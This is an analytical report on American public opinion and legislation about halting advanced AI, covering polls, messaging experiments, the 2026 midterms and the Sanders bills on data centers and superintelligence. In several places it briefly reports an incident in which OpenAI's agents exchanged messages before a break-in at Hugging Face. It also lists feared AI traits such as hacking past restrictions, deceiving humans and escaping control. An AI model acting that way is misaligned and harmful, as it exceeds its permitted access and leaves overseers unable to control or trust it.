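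People's answers can also be hard to reconcile. In the October 2025 survey in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least 14% must have said both (53 + 61 − 100). Both could be true, since a less intelligent machine could still launch nuclear missiles, but halt advocates describe a different danger, and a ban limited to superintelligence would not prevent that scenario.

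### How AI ranks among other issues

The clearest evidence on how important voters consider AI comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *NEW POLL*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

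This is strange if those voters meant what they said, since extinction would make every other issue irrelevant. Some may think it is far off, or that the government can do nothing about it. Others may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thought the danger would remain theoretical for people until they saw effects in their own lives. He compared it to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react to losing a constitutional right until the Supreme Court took it away in 2022.

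The break-in at Hugging Face happened about six weeks after that survey, and by October AI had become a significant issue for some voters. It still ranked well below the usual ones. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted on 8–12 October, in which people said which issues were among the most important to their vote:

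| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The jump from 6% in June to 35% in October doesn't measure how much more important AI became to the public, because AP-NORC let people name many issues while The Argument allowed only two. Nobody seems to have asked the same ranking question before and after the summer. The October result suggests that AI is now more than a specialist concern, although it covers every kind of worry about AI.

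Americans are more likely to be very concerned about several other effects of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about less human oversight of decisions, 54% about loss of privacy and 45% about lost jobs, compared with 18% about AI ending the human race. A politician who wanted to win votes on AI would have good reason to start with one of these more common concerns.

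### The November 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centers helped Democratic candidates in some races, while well-funded political committees that favored faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Opposition to data centers was widespread. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their community and 21% would support one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters gave similar answers in its exit polls. In an October Gallup survey, 30% of registered voters said data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47% said the same of the situation in Iran.

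But AI probably did not decide the national result. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Trump's approval rating had also fallen to between 32% and 36% in two polls that autumn, which would have hurt Republican candidates whatever their views on AI.

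Halt advocates can still benefit from anger about data centers. A community that blocks a new site makes it slower and more expensive for companies to expand their computing power. Legislators also saw that the industry's money did not guarantee victory, which may make them less afraid to support restrictions.

The alliance has limits, however, because residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else, while a halt would have to apply everywhere. Few of the winning candidates can claim that voters elected them to stop superintelligence.

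Neither party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's approach. Candidates from either party could so gain from a popular AI policy, but the polls give them more reason to campaign for safety standards or against a local data center than for a halt.

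## Experiments on whether extinction warnings persuade or backfire

People who read that AI could cause human extinction usually rate that danger somewhat higher afterward, and they do not seem to become less worried about the harm AI is already doing. It is less clear whether such warnings increase support for a halt, and the evidence that they get people to act is weak. When campaigners asked Americans to compare messages about AI, warnings about extinction did worst. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effect lasts, or how people react to a demand for a permanent ban.

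Researchers have measured belief in the risk, concern about AI's other harms, support for policies, and willingness to act. A message can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another, so an advocate and a critic who disagree about whether extinction warnings work may both be citing sound results.

### Belief in the risk

Early in 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, showed news articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% afterwards. They also ranked possible causes of extinction. On average, 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time, with the share ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

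The 40% figure is on the high side, because the Observatory counted people who ranked AI lower afterwards as unaffected. The study also had no control group, so something other than the articles and videos may have caused part of the change.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that the two political scientists ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. They randomly assigned people to read five short news items about AI causing a catastrophe, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

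The catastrophe stories had a small effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, enough for three or four to look significant by chance alone.

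A full article written to frighten people may have a larger effect. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. One article covered only the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and one began with fear and ended with hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% gave the extinction risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

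But readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset some of its effect. Making the danger sound worse may therefore alarm readers but also reduce their trust, although the alarm had the larger effect in this experiment.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a weaker result. The research group gave each of about 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments and asked, before and after they read it, how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap this large between the two groups would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

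One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which AI Impacts presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which was only about AI's contribution to making music. It did better than only two of the real arguments at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. People's opinions of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds.

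Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds produces much larger figures. In a pilot by Wilson, who advocates public education about AI's catastrophic risks, participants read about the subject for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who were already worried can easily answer yes to such a question, and telling a researcher that the material made no difference takes some effort. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked people for a number twice and found that most did not change it.

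### When people also hear the other side

The clearest sign of backfire comes from AI Impacts' first, much smaller poll, which showed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates generally went up.

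This matters because outside experiments, people rarely hear an extinction warning on its own. News reports quote a critic, and friends joke about killer robots. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the objection's effect and preserve the effect of the original argument. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, a largely sympathetic audience heard both objections and answers and still became more worried.

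Forty people are too few for a conclusive result, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling rather than randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. It called the whole project "small and scrappy". Most of the other experiments tested one-sided messages, though, so they probably overstate how well a warning persuades people who also hear counterarguments.

### Warnings from experts and company leaders

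Of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk. Halt advocates often make this appeal by pointing to scientists and executives who share their fears, and the extinction statement relied on it almost entirely.

A reader suggested that the result may be due to the 5% figure in the argument, given as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. People also tend to adjust their estimates toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If this explanation is right, the same argument with a figure of 50% might have raised estimates, and the result is weak evidence about trust in experts. AI Impacts did not test other figures.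 Only about 45 participants read each argument, so the exact ranking of the eleven arguments is unreliable.

Distrust may matter more when the experts run AI companies. In the summer of 2026, Engagious, a US firm that tests political messages, ran "dial tests", focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round script, used on 28 and 29 July, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

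In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that a real incident had made catastrophe plausible to people who had dismissed it as conjecture a few weeks earlier.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the groups cannot confirm it because Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive, as could three more weeks of news about AI. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the scripts, and the firm published neither the number of participants nor their scores. A controlled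 test would show the two scripts to similar groups in the same week.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed safeguards, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Evidently, people did not have to believe in the danger to support regulation. None of the six safeguards was a halt, so the groups do not show whether people would need that belief to support one. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

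### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi also tested what they call the distraction hypothesis, the claim by Emily Bender and others that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If it is correct, people who read about catastrophe should rate AI's present harms as less serious than the control group does. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing present harms such as bias and misinformation, how likely those harms were, and how large their impact would be.

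| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment in 2024 | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
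| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stories had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05. Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one critics predicted, although only one of those six is significant. The exception, the May result for impact, fits the distraction hypothesis but narrowly misses the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger June sample. Overall, the stories do not seem to have made readers complacent about present harms.

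This answers only part of the criticism, because Hoes and Gilardi did not study how editors or legislators divide their attention. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

From the start, people also rated present harms well above existential risks, both on likelihood and on AI's capability to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about the same, even though existential risks could end the human race. They may have given anything bad an 8 or a 9 without comparing the items, in which case the impact ratings would be weak evidence of their priorities.

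Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked people directly why they rejected an extinction warning. In the survey, 26% of people disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% (about 9% of everyone surveyed) said other priorities were more important, often naming climate change. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and for this group, at least, that comparison seems to have prompted them to judge AI less important than other problems.

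### Support for a pause, a ban or safety standards

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in survey data that perceived risk and lack of trust were moderately to strongly linked to support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI. This correlation does not prove that raising someone's estimate of the risk will win their support. A general dislike of technology companies, for example, could lead people both to see AI as risky and to favor restrictions.

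Johanna's experiment is the best evidence that a warning can increase support for a halt, though it tested only a six-month pause on some AI development. Participants read a summary of opinions for and against the pause and then gave their own view. A frightening article increased support most. Support was more likely among participants who felt afraid after reading and less likely among those who felt hopeful.

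The pattern for regulation was different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised support most on average, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, which may explain why it did at least as well as the others despite frightening people less.

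These results give some support to MIRI's view that blunt warnings suit drastic demands. But Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something else about the frightening one, such as a memorable example, might explain its effect. Because the study randomly assigned articles but not emotions, the link between fear and support for a pause is only a correlation. Johanna also admitted to testing "too many things without robust hypotheses" and advised caution. And a six-month pause requires far less sacrifice than a prohibition that might last decades.

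Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. Before ChatGPT existed, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested a one-sentence warning that some people think AI will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI further, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

Whether people back a halt also depends on the alternatives. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel a series of choices between two policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was a set of mandatory standards requiring companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.

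| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. Support for a ban on local data centers fell less, from 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

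In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66% preferred standards to the ban, at least 48% must have held both views (82 + 66 − 100). The two views are compatible, because a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would stop many systems that fall short of superintelligence. But they are bad news for groups like MIRI and PauseAI, which want a halt to start now.

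The AI Policy Institute, which favors safety standards, wrote the questions and did not test whether an extinction warning would change these choices. Researchers could easily test this by giving a warning to a random group of voters before they chose between standards and a ban. If the warning moved people from standards to the ban, it would help halt advocates specifically. If it only moved people away from no regulation, it would mainly help those who want AI development to continue under stricter rules.

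### Willingness to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is the wrong subject when campaigns need people to act as well as believe. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would most likely make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to compare messages instead of giving them all high marks.

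Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, with existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In the results, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

"Performance" here means how often people preferred one message to another. Nobody in the survey signed or wrote anything, and there was no control group, so a message could come last and still persuade people. The test also relied on people's own judgment of what was compelling, which proved unreliable in the case of AI Impacts' music argument. With only three messages per theme, wording could also make a large difference. One badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, while people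 chose the other two messages on that theme as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction look like a weak campaign subject. But they were recommending a strategy based on everyday harms, and the test favored it.

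They hope that anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, and that governments can later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They concede that the effort might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Even if this strategy succeeds, it may produce good regulation without halting advanced AI.

Participants in their own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the problem with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message about AI might therefore lead more people to retrain than to campaign.

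An experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, supports the same conclusion. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned some to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic version warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions. It increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on whether people were willing to sign a petition. The other two versions reduced that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points.

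Battiston and colleagues had put real petitions on Change.org, so they could also compare intentions with behavior. Almost 43% of participants intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the survey, which probably widened the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat "would make me act" as a forecast. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, and none of the statements was about extinction.

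Johanna found that both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would look for information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Nobody checked whether the conversations took place. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their article focuses on beliefs.

Searching the web is also a behavior, though it takes little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. This fits the argument that concrete stories get more attention. But someone worried by the extinction statement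 might well have searched for "AI risk" or a signatory's name instead. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data is volatile and does not predict lasting mobilization. Their data also ends before the break-in and the insiders' warnings of 2026.

### How long the effects last

Almost every experiment on extinction warnings measured people's answers within minutes of the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an immediate effect tends to persist, but it did not contact its own participants again.

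Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the main survey. The groups that had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in which policies they preferred. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. But campaigns always compete with other news, and a message whose effect fades within two months is of limited use unless people hear it repeatedly.

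The effect of an extinction warning might last longer than that of a politician's statement about jobs, because the warning is more surprising, or it might fade sooner if people find the warning hard to believe. Repetition could strengthen the effect or bore people. The polls do little to settle these questions, since concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024 while campaigners were still repeating the message.

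### Why extinction may be a hard message to act on

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever reminded them. They expect a line as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to attract attention and then provoke this defense. They add that people in AI safety, who were moved by such warnings, may be unusual and therefore poor judges of how others will react.

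The experiments do not fit this account well. Johanna's frightening article raised both perceived risk and willingness to learn more, whereas at least one should have fallen if avoidance were the main response. People might still put the subject out of their minds a week later, but Johanna did not measure that. Outside AI, many laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments for *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) and found no clear effect. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

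They also mention exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Someone with this bias would find a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself unrealistic. None of the experiments described here tested whether correcting the bias makes an extinction warning more convincing.

A third explanation, the lack of personal connection, has slightly better support. People remember information more easily when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with short stories, drafted with GPT-4 in 2023, in which vivid accounts raised concern about AI, particularly when they featured a sympathetic person. Because that person was a stranger rather than the reader, the experiment does not quite test personal connection.

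*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of imagining a danger in one's own life from the effect of a well-told story, though it deals with cuts to science funding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,007 people to three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing a personalized story with an AI system about their own medical care being delayed. A second group read an ordinary story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third used the same AI system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Researchers could use a similar design to test warnings about extinction.

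Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this view, extinction warnings need a real event to refer to. The Hugging Face story may have given Engagious's second-round participants one, which would explain their reaction better than fear of death. Science fiction may help as well, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that it makes AI takeover sound like the work of a film villain. Second-round participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves while becoming more concerned.

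Finally, a warning may frighten people without giving them anything useful to do. Research on fear appeals, mostly about health, suggests that this weakens a warning but rarely makes it backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect in the intended direction, and a larger one when they also told people how to avoid the danger. The review found no circumstances in which they backfired. These findings may not apply to warnings about AI, because nobody can prevent superintelligence alone in the way that a person afraid of a disease can get vaccinated.

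Johanna's results on regulation come closest to testing this explanation for AI. Support was higher among people who thought regulation would work, but this is again a correlation. Halt advocates propose a remedy, but it requires rival governments to agree on a treaty and enforce it. Researchers could test whether that remedy reassures or discourages people by giving everyone the same warning and varying only how achievable the treaty sounds.

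## Bills in the US Congress and the states

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in 2026 that would give halt advocates much of what they want. One would stop the construction of AI data centers, and the other would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has passed neither. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but these let companies keep developing it as long as they publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

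### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first bill of its kind. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is the clearest case of American politicians taking up the campaigns' statements. Its findings, the section that gives the reasons for a law, quote the pause letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if companies would not pause, and the Superintelligence Statement's two conditions for lifting a prohibition. The bill leaves out the extinction statement but quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

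The two open letters take up only a small part of the findings. Sanders relied more on statements by rich and powerful executives, several of whom predicted huge job losses. Even the passage from the pause letter begins with propaganda and the automation of work. He seems to have valued the letters mainly as admissions from the technology industry. Neither letter asked for a freeze on data centers, so he probably did not get that idea from them.

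The findings also show that some executives had become more open to a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Michaël Trazzi had asked DeepMind for much the same commitment during his hunger strike in 2025. Hassabis's remark was not a pledge, and there is no sign that the strike persuaded him.

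The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need. Existing data centers could stay open, so companies could keep training new models with the chips they already had. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would limit training itself.

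The moratorium would last until Congress passed further laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- workers share the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies
- affected communities can reject a data center, and the ones that go ahead create union jobs

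Only the first condition is about safety, and it lists "the future of humanity" after health, privacy and civil rights. A company could prove that its models were safe and still be unable to build because Congress had not dealt with electricity costs. Halt advocates might welcome the delay, but Congress could end it by satisfying every condition, without any scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe.

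To address foreign competition, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the conditions, so the rule would end most American exports of AI chips, including those to allies. This would slow foreign developers who depend on American hardware, but China could still use chips it made itself.

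Critics focused on the economic cost. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise costs for families (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) argued that ordinary Americans already benefit from AI, because companies make money only by selling people something worth more than its price, but it agreed with Sanders about ending subsidies. The sponsors presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for strong federal rules (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

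### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced a much more ambitious bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They released the text on 23 September, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI.

A system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. The summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets them out. They differ from each other as much as from the definitions that campaigners use:

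| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| MIRI's draft treaty of September 2025 | AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
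| Sanders and Casar, second test | AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down or weakening the US government |

The second test is very close to MIRI's wording, and the final bill is even closer. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill covers the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had briefed Sanders earlier in the year, so the phrase may have come from them. But others who write about AI risk use similar language, so the resemblance alone cannot prove that MIRI influenced the draft.

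The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These traits include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Developers would then submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore lead to licensing and could end within a few years if the department worked quickly, whereas MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. The ban on superintelligence and the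 precursor traits would remain after the pause ended and could have a larger effect.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves the company. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

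The United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to support them. Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. The domestic pause would start before China had agreed to anything, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to this. He replied that no other industry gets to set voluntary limits according to its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument for regulation but does not answer the objection about China.

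Sanders and Casar justified the bill with recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the break-in at Hugging Face. In it, Sanders and Casar criticize the company for taking nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to each stop or delay work if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It does not mention the pause letter or the Superintelligence Statement. Sanders had cited the campaigners' letters in March, but by September he had more recent evidence from the companies themselves.

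Some of their employees backed him. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should take the gamble.

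### Whether the ban would cover today's AI

The most serious criticism of the bill is that it would outlaw systems already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' own statements that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, and any one of the listed traits is enough to make a system illegal. The evaluation group METR had also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether that counts as greatly accelerating research, but the bill would also cover a system that simply automates research.

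The other traits cause similar problems. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a ban on the capacity to deceive could cover products that have never deceived anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. A court might read the traits more narrowly, but developers who risk 20 years in prison would be reluctant to rely on that.

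Even the main definition might cover existing AI, because it requires AI only to "match or exceed" human performance on "a broad range" of tasks, rather than outperform everyone on essentially all of them. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If he was right, Astra already met the summary's definition of superintelligence. Later news reports describe the first test as covering only AI that exceeds human ability, which would be slightly stricter.

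Casar replied to such worries that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. In an interview quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people could no longer control it or turn it off. Most of today's products would not fit that description. Neither part of the bill's definition depends on whether people can switch a system off, so his description is much narrower than the bill's definition.

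According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the banned trait. This could work for some hacking or weapons knowledge, but developers do not yet know how to reliably remove a general-purpose model's ability to deceive people. Removing a model's ability to help with AI research might require removing much of its programming skill.

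The bill covers today's AI partly on purpose, because Sanders and Casar think companies have already lost control of it. The name does not make this clear, so a voter could easily support banning superintelligence without realizing that the bill might also remove the chatbot they use at work.

Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often cannot predict which abilities a model will gain during training, so a researcher could go to prison for taking a risk without intending to build anything illegal. People with the high-doom view would probably defend this rule, because they think a superintelligence built by accident would be just as deadly and that researchers who are unsure what a training run will produce should not start it.

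Other opponents thought even a well-defined ban would give up too many benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower families' costs. The bill would allow some of those advances after the pause if the department approved them. The loss would depend on how many of the benefits require systems with the banned traits. Automated research, one of those traits, may be the most valuable of them.

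Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, also opposed the bill, though he liked much of it (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He wanted an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one of several years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

### The bill's prospects

A poll published a week after the announcement found that 68% of American voters supported the bill (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). The sponsors had not yet released the text, so the voters were reacting to a short description and could not have known about the bill's list of banned traits. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban by about three to one. The idea sounds good to most people, but the 68% figure doesn't show that they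 would choose it over ordinary regulation.

Congress had several milder options. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, a prominent progressive, responded to the bill's release by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

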